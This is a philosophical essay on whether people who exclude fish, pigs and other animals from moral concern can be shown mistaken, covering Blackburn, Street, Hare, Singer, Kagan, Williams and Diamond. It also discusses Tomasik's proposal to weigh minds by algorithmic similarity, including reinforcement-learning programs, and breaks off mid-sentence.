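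Blackburn would say that she is wrong and that callous people are poor judges of value, and she would reply that sentimental people are the poor judges. He can tell her again about the fish, and if she is still unmoved, he can disapprove of that too. To this extent, his critics are right that he is only restating his disapproval.

This matters less if she was relying on an *argument* that she may ignore the fish because there are no independent moral facts. Blackburn accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion without contradicting himself. She might still ignore the fish, but she can't justify doing so by citing anti-realism. Blackburn claims no more than this. He thinks many philosophers long to refute villains by standards the villains themselves have to accept, but he doubts that such a refutation exists or that it would improve anyone's behaviour. He would rather educate people's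 feelings.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

Street is an anti-realist herself, but she thinks Blackburn is trying to keep the benefits of realism without its problems. Evolution has shaped our values, and it would have favoured creatures who valued their own survival whether or not survival is valuable. So if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to them. Street argues that quasi-realists face this problem as much as realists do, once they have earned the right to talk about independent moral truth.

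Blackburn replies that we can only assess what evolution has done by using the values we have. He is confident that happiness is better than misery, for example, so he thinks evolution got that right. He also doubts that Street can do without independence. He asks whether she can reject it and still say that there has been any moral progress since the days of bear-baiting.

On Street's view, which she calls Humean constructivism, something is a reason for a person if her judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all her other judgements about reasons. People can still make many mistakes about their reasons. If the woman thinks that an animal's pain is always a reason to help it, but makes an exception of fish only because they are slimy, then she is probably wrong by her own lights. But if all her judgements fit together, they have no further standard to meet.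 Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard disagree, because they think that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to some moral requirements, whereas Street thinks that such reasoning alone commits us to very little.

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street accepts what follows from this about "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose very strange values fit together perfectly. One of them, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. He isn't confused about the facts, and nothing else he values counts against torture. On Street's view, he has a reason to torture people.

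The title of Street's paper refers to a case of Derek Parfit's. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is plainly irrational because it draws an arbitrary line between similar pains. The case also illustrates his wider charge that subjectivists can't account for future reasons. Shemmer (2020) examines this charge in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*.

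Whether the man is irrational may depend on whether he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Yetter Chappell discusses Street's treatment of the case. If the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, his preferences change at midnight on Monday, and he bitterly regrets having booked an agonising operation for Tuesday. His earlier self was in effect working against his Tuesday self, and it is hard to call someone coherent if this happens every week. If he is still indifferent during the operation, he has no such conflict, but the case is also much less disturbing, because a man who doesn't mind a sensation at all is arguably not suffering from it.

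The same defense doesn't work for the woman, even though her indifference to fish is stable and she never comes to regret it, because the fish minds being hurt. In the harmonious version of the Tuesday case, nobody has anything to complain about. Caligula and the woman both have victims, who are no better off because the people hurting them are coherent.

Street offers several replies to those who find her verdict on Caligula repugnant. She thinks it very unlikely that any actual person has perfectly coherent beliefs and values. If we did manage to imagine such a Caligula in full detail, she thinks, it would seem less strange that he had a reason to do what he does. Even if he has a reason to torture people, our own values give us excellent reasons to stop him and lock him up. She also seems to separate what a person has most reason to do from what is morally wrong in the ordinary sense.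 We could then still say that Caligula acts wrongly, while admitting that he has no reason to stop.

These replies are less comforting when the victims are fish. A perfectly coherent torturer is hypothetical, but a person who goes fishing, doesn't care about fish, and has no other values that give her reason to care may not be rare. Street's last two points apply better here. Even if the woman has no reason to throw the fish back, Tomasik may have a reason to throw it back for her, or to campaign for a law requiring her to. He can also call what she does wrong, as long as he doesn't mean that she has misjudged her own reasons.

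### What realism would add

A moral realist will want to tell her that she *has* misjudged them. In *An Ethical Dialogue*, a conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist, the realist compares wrongness to a notice that hangs on an act and forbids it, and that we did not put there. If leaving a fish to suffocate carries such a notice, the woman has failed to read it.

Tomasik would ask why she should care about the notice, just as he asked why anyone should care about a pain particle. Realists like Parfit reply that the fact that an act would put someone in agony is a reason against it, whether or not anyone cares. They compare a person who gives this fact no weight to someone who gives no weight to strong evidence. If they are right, she should care about the notice because there is a reason to.

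So a realist can tell a perfectly coherent excluder that she is mistaken about what she has reason to do, and Street can't. The realist's difference from Blackburn is less clear, because Blackburn can also say that she is mistaken, and that she would be mistaken even if everyone agreed with her. Realists think he isn't entitled to mean by this what they mean, but he and a realist would say much the same to her on the deck.

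Realism does not give anyone a way to make her care, either. She can grant that there may be such a reason and still not care about it. The realist can call her irrational, but that may trouble her no more than being called cruel. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) points out that conclusions about what is good, or about what we should do, ideally lead to action, unlike conclusions in science. It is unclear whether a fact could do this by itself, since someone could learn exactly which acts the word "good" applies to and still wonder what to do.

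Some realists may face the same problem about disagreement as simple subjectivists. Reductive realists hold that moral properties are just more ordinary properties. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, notes that critics often accuse them of relativism, saying their view allows two conflicting moral judgements to both be true. This could happen if "wrong" referred to harm to human beings when the woman used it, and to harm to any creature that can suffer when Tomasik did. Streumer argues that reductive realists can answer the charge by making the same moves as quasi-realists, and he suggests that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If he is right, reductive realists can say no more against the woman than Blackburn can.

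If there is an independent moral truth, it might also be that only human beings matter and fish don't, in which case Tomasik would be the one who had made a mistake. Street uses this kind of possibility against realists. She argues that if there is an independent truth about what matters, we are probably as bad at recognising it as Caligula is, or as eccentrics who devote themselves to counting blades of grass or clasping their hands. There are countless coherent sets of values, and we would be lucky if ours were the correct one.

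In *Moral Lottery* (2011), Chappell replies that Street has assumed the wrong odds. We should give each lottery ticket the same tiny chance of winning because we know how lotteries work. We don't know anything similar about moral systems, and he sees no reason to think that a system devoted to torture is as likely to be true as one that condemns it. This seems right, and it shows that a realist can be confident that fish matter. But the woman can make the same reply and put most of her confidence in the view that fish don't matter. If realism is true, at least one of them is mistaken, but neither has an argument that the other must accept, and in that respect they are no better placed than Ann and Ben.

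The exclusion objection is therefore reduced to a point about proof. Unless they are simple subjectivists, anti-realists can say without qualification that the woman does wrong, give the fish's suffering as the reason, and try to stop her. Neither they nor realists can produce an argument that would move every coherent person who leaves animals out, although realists can add that such a person is in error whether or not she ever finds out. How many people can resist argument in this way depends on how many of them are coherent. A woman who ignores fish but grieves over her dog may not be, and R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgements must apply alike to all similar cases, would have asked her how the fish and the dog differ.

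## What consistency requires of the line we draw

The woman can't explain the difference by saying that her dog has fur, because she would grieve just as much over a hairless dog. A better answer would be that she has lived with the dog for nine years. That is probably what moves her, and she can apply the same reason to other people. If a man had kept a carp in his pond for nine years, she would expect him to be upset when it died.

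Both answers are attempts to satisfy a principle that almost everyone in this debate accepts. If I give two beings different amounts of concern, I need a difference between them that I consider relevant, and I have to count that difference wherever else it appears. Tomasik's regularity condition is similar. It seems wrong to him to treat some minds very differently from others unless their traits differ by a correspondingly large amount. He borrows the term from mathematics, where a regularity condition keeps a function from behaving wildly, for example by jumping when its input has barely changed. On Reducing Suffering, he complains about ethical views that "gerrymander" minds, as politicians do when they draw contorted electoral districts to get the result they want.

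Someone who holds that only humans matter can answer this complaint by saying that her line follows a large difference, since there is a wide gap in behaviour between humans and our nearest living relatives. The rule would be harder to defend if our ancestors were all alive today. Humans and pigs have a common ancestor that lived tens of millions of years ago, and an unbroken chain of mothers and children connects it to every living person. Each child was very like its mother, yet the rule would have to put some mother outside the line and her child inside it. Because these ancestors are dead, nobody has to apply the rule to them.

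Regularity is also compatible with caring very little about other animals. Tomasik guesses, with numbers he admits he made up, that a dog might matter half as much as a human, a chicken a quarter as much and an insect 1/150 as much. Someone whose concern fell off a million times faster could still avoid sudden jumps.

### Where "relevant" hides the dispute

The relevant-difference principle is useful for exposing reasons that aren't really someone's reasons, like the dog's fur, but it doesn't determine which differences are relevant. If the woman says that the dog and the fish both fall outside her concern because neither is human, she has named a difference and applied it to both. A critic who says that species is irrelevant is making a moral claim that doesn't follow from the principle. To show that the woman is *inconsistent*, the critic has to start from her own standards.

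Tomasik inadvertently illustrates that consistency doesn't settle which features should count. He imagines that the brain scores other beings by adding up weighted features, and his sample formula gives 2 points for being human, 1.5 for having desires, 0.7 for having eyes and 0.5 for being able to scream. He isn't defending these weights. A formula that gave a very large number of points for being human and none for anything else would be just as consistent.

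The best-known argument against such a formula relies on a stronger principle, that we should give equal consideration to equal interests. Peter Singer holds this principle, and his book *Animal Liberation* (1975) made "speciesism" a familiar word. Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, sets out the argument's two premises: equal interests matter equally, and speciesism implies that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other animals. It follows that speciesism is false. Two interests are equal here if satisfying them would change their owners' welfare by the same amount. If a human and an octopus have equally bad pains, the speciesist thinks the human's pain matters more just because a human has it.

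The argument is valid, and Lee thinks it is sound. But the first premise is a substantive moral view, and people reject it for reasons that have nothing to do with animals. Some think a murderer's deserved suffering matters less than the same suffering in an innocent person, and others think benefits matter more when they go to the badly off. These people may be mistaken, but they haven't contradicted themselves, and neither has a speciesist who rejects the premise.

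In a passage that Lee quotes, the philosopher Shelly Kagan adds that Singer also draws a line, since he counts only the interests of beings that can feel. Kagan says that speciesism is no more a mere prejudice than this "sentientism" is. Lee makes the good point in reply that some non-human animals clearly have interests, whereas nothing without consciousness clearly has any. So Singer can ignore a stone without discounting anything that is good or bad for it, but a speciesist can't do the same with a pig.

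### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare thought that logic could do more than this. He held that moral judgements are universal prescriptions. In a passage quoted by *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), he says we misuse the word "ought" if we tell someone that she ought to do something but allow that someone in her position, in a situation with all the same properties, ought not to. On this view, names and pronouns can't make a moral difference, so "because it's me" is never a moral reason.

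Suppose that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B would like to say that he ought to have A locked up. But that commits him to saying that C ought to have him locked up in the same circumstances, which he doesn't accept. *Hare on Universalizability* explains that C need not have any such plan, because B only has to suppose the case. B must ignore the fact that he is the creditor, but he must still consider the wishes of the people in each position.

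We can apply this test to a man who buys bacon and gives pigs no moral weight. A sow spends weeks in a crate too narrow for her to turn round in, and he says the farmer may keep her there. Would he prescribe the same treatment for himself if he were in the sow's position? Philosophy Now's *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights* objects that a similar thought experiment, in which aliens farm us as we farm animals, puts us in the animals' place but leaves our human minds intact.

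Hare's test avoids this flaw if we run it properly, because the customer has to take on the sow's wishes along with her position. He should imagine having sore legs and a strong urge to build a nest, with no straw and no room, rather than missing his books or dreading the slaughterhouse for months. Run this way, the test counts heavily against the crate, but it is less clear what it implies about killing a pig that has had a good life and doesn't expect to be killed.

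The customer might still say yes. Hare called such a person a fanatic, and his example was a Nazi so committed that he prescribes his own extermination if he should turn out to be a Jew. The Nazi has followed the rule about "ought" perfectly. In his later work Hare argued that this position is unstable, because if I fully represent to myself what someone else is suffering, I must acquire an equally strong preference not to suffer like that in their place. So a fanatic who really understood what he was doing to his victims couldn't assent to undergoing it himself. Hare took this to be a conceptual truth, but the encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* points out that if it isn't one, fanaticism is still an option.

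It probably isn't one. People sometimes understand exactly how bad a punishment would be and still think they ought to undergo it if they committed the crime, even though they would hate it.

It is also much easier to be a fanatic about pigs, because the customer will never turn out to be a pig, whereas the Nazi might really discover that he has Jewish grandparents. Hare's test doesn't depend on this risk, but when someone prescribes something that could never happen to him, it is hard to know whether he means it. The customer could also question the test itself, since it is unclear in what sense the animal in the crate would be him if it had a pig's body, memories and wishes. The test works best on people who have never considered the sow's position, and some of them will change their minds when they do.

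### The argument from species overlap

Most people who leave pigs out of their moral concern say they do so because pigs can't talk, reason about right and wrong, or plan their lives, not just because pigs aren't human. The argument from species overlap, also called the argument from marginal cases, is aimed at these people.

1. The customer gives pigs no weight because they all lack some capacity, such as language.
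2. If lacking this capacity is enough to exclude a pig, it is enough to exclude anyone who lacks it.
3. Some human beings lack it.
4. The customer doesn't exclude those human beings, and thinks it would be wrong to.
5. So lacking the capacity is not, by his own standards, enough to exclude a pig.

The second step is the relevant-difference principle. The third is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on which people we compare with pigs. A healthy newborn can't talk or plan either, but the customer may reply that she soon will. The argument therefore relies on people with profound cognitive disabilities from birth, who will never have more of these abilities than a pig has. The customer could choose a less demanding capacity that all of them have, such as being able to feel pain, but pigs can feel pain too.

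He might also say that we protect such people for the sake of their families. But hardly anyone thinks it would be fine to hurt a disabled orphan.

The fourth step is the one we can't justify by appealing to consistency. Someone who notices that he has treated a pig and a disabled child differently for no good reason can remove the inconsistency by caring more about the pig or less about the child. Singer's views show that such arguments can go either way. He accepts some conclusions about killing infants that most people find appalling. Bernard Williams points out that Singer agrees with opponents of abortion that anyone who accepts abortion must accept infanticide too. The opponents treat this as a reason to reject abortion, whereas Singer treats it as a reason to accept some infanticide.

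Some readers find the discussion distasteful or suspect a trick. *Marginal Cases on Trial*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that it is silly to debate whether we may farm babies, but blames this on the view the argument is meant to refute, which is that a being's intelligence decides whether it matters. That seems fair. The argument works very well against someone who sincerely offers intelligence as the test but would never apply it to a child.

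But it may not change how he treats pigs, because intelligence may never have been his reason. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, suggests a way to find out. A doctor has a scarce heart drug that works less well in black patients on average, and she uses race as a rough guide to who will benefit. When she learns that genetic ancestry is a better guide, she switches to that, because she only ever cared whether the drug would work. Now imagine glasses that show a bright aura around rational, self-aware beings. If people used species only as a rough guide to rationality, they would buy the glasses and start treating humans without an aura as they now treat pigs. Jaquet does not believe they would, and concludes that talk of mental abilities is mostly a rationalisation people produce when asked to justify themselves.

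### Beings that could have been persons

Kagan thinks there is a principled view behind these reactions after all. He asks us to picture Superman dying in agony from Kryptonite, and suggests that hardly anyone would think his pain matters less because he isn't human. Kagan makes the same point about the alien in the film *E.T.*, and concludes that hardly any of us are speciesists. Singer describes using the film for nearly the opposite purpose in Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights*, to make students reconsider the assumption that moral concern stops at the boundary of our species.

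Kagan suggests that we really believe *modal persons* matter more than other beings. A person, in this sense, is someone rational and self-aware, and a modal person is someone who either is a person or could have been one. This seems to answer the overlap argument. A man whose brain was damaged before birth is no more rational than a pig, but unlike the pig, he could have been a person.

But some humans could not have been persons either. Jaquet describes two women, Grace and Jane, with equally severe disabilities. Something went wrong while Grace was an embryo, whereas Jane's condition is genetic. On Kagan's view, Grace is a modal person and Jane isn't, or is one to a much lesser degree, so Jane's interests matter much less. Kagan says he has this intuition, though he can see why others might not. Jaquet says nobody he has asked shares it.

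Jaquet also imagines that by 2040 a safe treatment can make fish rational, but people decide to use it only on humans. Every fish would then be a being that could have been a person, yet it is hard to believe that fish would matter more because of a treatment they never received.

Kagan could try to avoid such results by changing which possibilities count, but that creates other problems. McMahan argues in *On 'Modal Personism'* that the view has a very narrow scope if it covers only beings that once had the potential to become persons and have lost it. If it also covers beings that still have that potential, he argues, it has implausible implications about abortion and certain animals. For example, according to a passage quoted by BioEdge, the interests of a mature human foetus would matter more than the comparable interests of a severely impaired adult whose abilities were no greater.

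Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan has misconstrued the argument of *Animal Liberation*. He also denies that the alternative is new, because philosophers in the natural-law tradition have long held that we have a special status as members of a species whose typical members are persons, and critics have attacked this view at length. The natural-law view differs slightly from the view about what an individual could have been, and it handles Jane's case better, because she belongs to our species whatever caused her disability. But it makes her status depend on other people's abilities. If most pigs became rational overnight, an ordinary pig that hadn't changed would matter more than it did before.

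### Being human as a reason

Williams thinks it is a mistake to look for a capacity at all. In *The Human Prejudice*, he observes that if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we mobilise everything we can to rescue them without needing to know anything else about them, because "it's a human being" already works as a reason.

Williams's critics say that "he's white" worked as a reason too. Williams replies that it mostly didn't. Few racists thought that mentioning someone's race was enough to justify themselves. They made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people, and these claims helped to keep the system going. People who rescue humans from fires don't rely on similar claims about what humans can do. Williams adds that it is already a prejudice for a white man to think the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them", but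 that with animals this is the only question there could be, because they can't argue back.

He also denies that preferring humans has to involve believing they are more important to the universe. Nothing is important to the universe, and humans are simply more important *to us*. He asks Singer in return why self-awareness should be morally relevant when being human isn't. If the answer is that we happen to value self-awareness, we happen to value human beings as well.

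To Williams, even impartial concern about suffering seems to need a human point of view. Utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet if he could.

Williams imagines kind and reasonable aliens who want to run our societies for us and painlessly remove some of our cultural peculiarities. He uses the case to show what a preference for humans involves. People who resisted under the banner "Defend humanity" would be appealing to loyalty to their species, and he says the question is ultimately which side you are on. He thinks that species loyalty is already one of our ethical concepts, and that we rarely notice it because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

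Singer answered in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011) that people have asked "Whose side are you on?" before, in wars and in ethnic or ideological conflicts, to suggest that anyone with doubts is a traitor. He grants that all the values we discuss are human in the sense that humans formulated them, but this doesn't show that they have to favour humans.

Singer seems to be right that loyalty can't settle the matter. Williams's contrast with racism depends on what racists have usually said. A racist who dropped the false claims about intelligence and said only "they aren't our people" would be giving a reason of the same form as Williams's. Williams rightly allows that there can be ethical arguments about the merits of any loyalty, but those arguments must appeal to more than the fact that someone has it. But he does show that a person can favour humans without believing anything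 false or confused. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends the similar claim that someone can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced, though its argument differs from Kagan's, which it says many philosophers found deeply unsatisfactory.

Williams does, however, say that we have reasons to extend our sympathies to other animals, and he treats this as part of being humane, so his view doesn't justify ignoring pigs. His loyalty to humans is like a mother's preference for her own children, which doesn't require her to think that other people's children don't count.

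Cora Diamond rejects the search for a capacity even more thoroughly. In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), she points out that we don't eat our dead, even when they have died in accidents and their flesh would be perfectly good. A corpse has no capacities or interests, so these can't explain why we don't eat it. She thinks that not being something to eat is part of our idea of a human being, as are having a name and being given a funeral. We didn't adopt these practices because we had first discovered that humans have some impressive ability. If Diamond is right, people care about a profoundly disabled child as a fellow human being with a human life to live, and the overlap argument is wrong to treat their concern as depending on her capacities.

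This is convincing as a description of how most of us think about other people, but less so as a defence of drawing the line at humans, because slave owners also had settled practices about who sat at the table and who got a proper burial. Diamond, who isn't trying to defend meat eating, thinks that we can come to see animals as fellow creatures, and that people who do so extend the way we respond to one another without having to find a property that pigs and people share.

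### The neighbour

Suppose a blood test before an operation shows that your neighbour of twenty years isn't biologically human. His ancestors evolved on another planet, and he didn't know it either. He has fed your cat, lent you his ladder and told you about his divorce. Now he is in a hospital bed, in pain. Does his pain matter?

If someone you had known for twenty years turned out not to be human, a rule that counts only members of the human species would imply that his pain doesn't matter and never did, and that you were wrong to think it did. Few people could accept this, although in an experiment that Jaquet cites, over half of the participants would rescue a human before an equally intelligent alien.

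You could say that he is obviously human in the sense that counts, whatever the laboratory found. Jaquet expects people to insist that two characters invented by Travis Timmerman are also human, and that the biologists' definitions are wrong. The first is Anomaly, a baby born to two human parents. Because of a huge mutation, she could never have children with a human, so on a genetic definition she belongs to another species. She looks like any other baby, but her mind will never develop beyond a dog's. The second is Irene, a disabled woman. A mad scientist has made her look exactly like a dog without altering her DNA.

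But then it is hard to say what "human" means. We call Anomaly human because of her parents and her face, Irene because of her DNA and her past, and your neighbour because of his conversation and his ladder. We seem to decide first whom we care about and then call them human. If so, their being human can't be our reason for caring.

A rule based on the capacity to reason includes the neighbour, who could reason before the blood test and still can. But if he has a daughter with a profound cognitive disability, the rule excludes her and every other human with a similar disability. If we require only the capacity to suffer, the rule includes both her and the pigs.

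If the rule is based on relationships, he matters because he is your neighbour and friend, which seems true to how you would feel at the hospital. But his cousin, whom you have never met, and most other people would not matter, while a pet pig would. You could widen the rule to include anyone you *could* have such a friendship with, but it would then depend on what someone is capable of, and the daughter may be excluded again.

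Someone who wants to include the neighbour and the daughter but exclude the pigs could combine the rules and say that a being matters if it is human, can reason, or is a close relative of someone who can. Tomasik would call this gerrymandering. But the combined rule is consistent, and having several parts doesn't make it suspicious, since people do care about others for more than one reason. It becomes suspicious if she added each part only after checking whom it would let in. Tomasik admits that he dislikes contorted rules partly because of a taste for system and elegance, which she may not share. But if the neighbour's suffering was what moved her at the hospital, then she cares about something that pigs experience too, and she needs to explain why it doesn't matter when it happens to them.

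A person who cares only about human beings, and cares about them because they are human, doesn't face this question. She has never claimed that intelligence matters, so disabled children are no problem for her view. She accepts that her dog matters only as a companion whose death would make her sad, and that she owes the neighbour no concern for the neighbour's own sake. Like Hare's fanatic, she applies the view to herself, and agrees that nobody would owe her such concern if her blood test gave the same result as the neighbour's. None of this is contradictory, so no appeal to consistency will move her. But very few of the people who eat bacon hold this view, and most of those who do would abandon it if they faced the hospital case.

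It also deprives her of an argument against other people. When a man tells her that only his own nation matters, she can't object that nationality is an arbitrary place to stop, because she refuses to justify her own line and he can say that he cares about his compatriots in just the way she cares about humans. She can still oppose him, since the foreigners he ignores are human and she cares about them.

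## Similarity between algorithms as a measure of concern

If the neighbour's pain matters because of what he is going through, the pig's pain may matter for the same reason, and we need a way to tell how much of the same thing is happening in the pig. Tomasik suggests starting with ourselves. When I burn my hand, I already care a great deal about the processes that happen in my brain. I can then care about a neighbour, a pig or a fish in proportion to how closely the processes in them resemble mine.

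He means a resemblance between algorithms, not bodies. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and the same one can run on very different materials. For example, people can do long division with a pencil or with pebbles. If the neighbour's alien brain handles pain in much the way mine does, it doesn't matter that his cells evolved on another planet.

Tomasik guesses that this kind of concern has several motives. Animals evolved to look after their relatives and to cooperate with partners, and people also imagine themselves in another creature's place and prefer tidy principles. When he looks at how some other brain works and thinks "that's kind of like me", he may be drawing on all of these. A person with different motives might not be moved by the resemblance, so the proposal is for people who are already inclined to extend their concern and want to know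 how far.

### Being unable to tell which mind you are

Suppose that doctors put you to sleep, make an atom-for-atom copy of you, and lay the copy on an identical table. When you wake up, you can't tell whether you are the original. According to Tomasik's Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were, even if you could find out by asking a doctor.

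Tomasik applies the criterion to a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace your neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron did, so you go on thinking and behaving as before. If the surgeons did this overnight, you would wake up and notice nothing, and Tomasik concludes that your silicon brain would matter as much as your old one. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter how thick the wires are, or whether the signals in your optic nerve come from real light or from a machine that imitates it. With more hesitation, he also applies the criterion to something that looks less like a mind, a program that stores the position of every particle in your body as a long list of numbers and keeps updating the list. He points out that a brain, seen closely enough, is also just tiny particles changing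 position.

The silicon brain test will not persuade someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel. She can agree that the silicon brain would report no change, since the surgeons chose the chips to ensure this. But the test assumes that both brains contain a "you" who could notice a difference, and she thinks the silicon brain would have nobody in it to feel anything.

Tomasik recognised this hidden assumption when he wrote the essay, and in 2016 he added that the criterion was slightly inadequate. We have to decide which systems are versions of you before we can apply it, and he doubted there was a precise way to do so. A simulation might copy your neurons but not their atoms, or only your general behaviour. He also found it hard to say what "telling" involves. If it means stating correctly which mind you are, a person with severe aphasia, who can't produce statements, can't tell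 herself apart from anything. Letting her press a button instead wouldn't help if she were also paralysed.

Even a repaired measure would cover only versions of oneself, because you can distinguish yourself from another person by recalling some obscure fact about your childhood. Tomasik says he could distinguish himself from a farmer in rural Mexico by checking whether he can do integral calculus, but the farmer obviously still matters.

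### Feelings, mirrors and lookup tables

Tomasik therefore adds a Criterion of Conscious Feeling. A being meets it if it can reflect on its emotions, explicitly or implicitly, as feeling like something. Its emotions are then what is good or bad. Because implicit reflection counts, babies and animals that can't put this into words can meet the criterion. Tomasik uses "feeling like something" only as a rough description of a family of processes.

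If this criterion is right, differences that don't affect a being's emotions don't affect how much it matters. A person who has read the last Harry Potter book doesn't matter more than one who hasn't. And if a pig runs nearly the same algorithm for feeling satisfied as Socrates did, its satisfaction has comparable worth to his, at least to the extent that the worth depends on that algorithm.

The criterion is hard to turn into a test. Tomasik thinks that recognising oneself in a mirror is fairly good evidence of consciousness in the animals alive today, though dogs may fail only because they rely on smell. But an engineer could easily build a robot that compares its reflection with a stored picture of its face and announces "I see myself." Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, compares this to Campbell's law, according to which people corrupt any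 simple measure once decisions depend on it. He also describes a program that checks a variable called "mood", then smiles if the value is happy or cries if it is sad. This means it responds to its own internal state, but hardly anyone would be tempted to feel sorry for it if the variable were called "x7".

A robot could pass any test of behaviour by using a giant lookup table that stores a response to every possible history of events. If you insulted it, it would find the matching entry and cry, just as a person would. Tomasik thinks this robot probably isn't conscious, because what matters to him is the process that produces the behaviour, and the robot does nothing like the processing that comes between an insult and a person's tears.

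This fits awkwardly with his view that we could swap an unconscious part of the brain, such as one that sorts images, for a different mechanism that gave the same outputs. If we may do that with every part, it is unclear why we may not replace the whole brain with a lookup table. He answers that the method matters more the closer a part is to the core of what we call consciousness, though he admits that the core has no precise boundary. That seems reasonable, but we then have to decide which parts belong to the core before we can say how similar two minds are.

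### Counting the bells and whistles

Tomasik thinks that many abilities each contribute something to how much a mind matters, since no single ability seems to be what makes it matter. A person who lost her language would keep most of her value. If you went on removing abilities one at a time until something like a rock was left, he sees no step at which all the value would disappear at once. He calls these abilities "bells and whistles", a phrase he takes from Carl Shulman, because they are added to basic operations such as learning from reward or broadcasting a signal to the rest of the brain. An insect has fewer of them than a human, so on this view it matters to a lesser degree.

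The same reasoning leads him to computer programs that learn from reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number as a reward, and becomes more inclined to do whatever brought more reward than it expected. Tomasik argues in four steps:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many operations relevant to well-being a mind performs and how complex they are.
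2. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
3. These operations are relevant to well-being.
4. So the programs deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral concern.

He adds that people who think consciousness is all-or-nothing should still give some probability to the programs' having experiences that matter.

His evidence for the second step is a close match between a formula and the brain. Many such programs compute a prediction error,

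δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, V(s) is how much reward the program expected from its previous situation, V(s′) is how much it expects from the new one, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose that it expected 5, received 2, now expects 4, and has a γ of 0.9. Then δ is 2 + 3.6 − 5 = 0.6, so things have gone slightly better than expected and it becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain behave very much like δ.

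But δ may not be the part that matters. Tomasik points out that learning is different from liking. After training, an animal's dopamine surges at a signal that predicts food, whereas the pleasure comes mainly from eating the food. He suggests that pleasure corresponds more closely to r than to δ. In a simple program, however, r is just an input number, and nothing else may happen that resembles enjoying a meal. So the resemblance that scientists have established best is in how brains and programs learn, but the third step needs a resemblance in how well or badly things go for them. Tomasik can reply that he is claiming only a very small weight, for which even a crude resemblance would be enough.

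Things with small moral weights can matter a lot in large numbers. Suppose that a dog counts for half as much as a person and a simple program counts for a millionth as much as a person. Three million programs, which someone could easily run, would then count for as much as six dogs. Tomasik doesn't conclude that we should care about as many things as possible, because he says we have a fixed budget of care, and caring more about abstract algorithms means caring less about animals that are being eaten alive. He doesn't want to worry about the currents in a stream unless somebody can show him a specific resemblance to something he already cares about.

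### Scoring a pig

We can use Tomasik's sample formula to see how much depends on its weights, which he doesn't defend. It gives 1 point for intelligence, 0.3 for reinforcement learning, and other points for being human, having desires, having eyes and being able to scream. His list is open-ended, but we can work with the six features he names.

A typical human has all six and scores 2 + 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.3 = 6.0. Suppose we give a pig nothing for intelligence, which is harsh. It still has desires and eyes, can scream, and learns from reward, so it scores 3.0, half the human's total. If we remove the points for being human, the human's score falls to 4.0 and the pig's stays the same.

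| Points for being human | Human's score | Pig's score | Pig's score as a share of the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 100 | 104 | 3 | about 3% |

In general, if being human is worth *s* points, the pig's share is 3/(4 + *s*). The customer who buys bacon can make this as small as he likes by raising *s*, without denying any fact about pigs. So the exclusion objection now applies to the choice of *s*. How much the pig matters on a similarity score depends on the weights, and he can choose weights that suit him.

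He can't reduce the pig's share to exactly zero this way, but he could by multiplying the other points by 1 for humans and by 0 for everything else. Tomasik accepts that features may interact instead of simply adding up.

In fact, the features should interact. Otherwise, a doll with glass eyes and a recorded scream would get 1.2 points, a fifth of a human's score, if we counted these as eyes and screaming, and Tomasik doesn't want us to care about dolls. A fish loses half a point compared with the pig because it can't scream, although its silence is little evidence of what is happening in its brain. Eyes and screams seem better as evidence that a creature can suffer than as reasons to care about it. Comparing algorithms is supposed to let us look beyond such outward signs.

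### Whether a wall runs your mind

To compare algorithms, we have to know which algorithm a thing is running, and some philosophers argue that this question has no good answer. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam argued more generally that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

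A machine might go through the states A, B, A in three seconds. If you watched a wall for three seconds and wrote down the exact arrangement of its molecules at each second, you could label the first arrangement "A", the second "B" and the third "A". Under this labelling, the wall has done what the machine did. With a long enough list of labels, you could also match the wall to your brain during a toothache. If running the right algorithm is enough for suffering, the wall seems to be suffering too, and under different labels it would be in bliss.

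Tomasik replies that some interpretations are much more natural than others. In an ordinary computer, a short rule such as "high voltage means 1 and low voltage means 0" applies everywhere and all the time. The labels for the wall have to specify a separate meaning for each arrangement at each moment, so whoever writes the list has to put the whole computation into it. Tomasik proposes to count every interpretation of a physical system but to give less weight to the complicated ones. If V is the moral value of a computation and w is the weight of an interpretation, then

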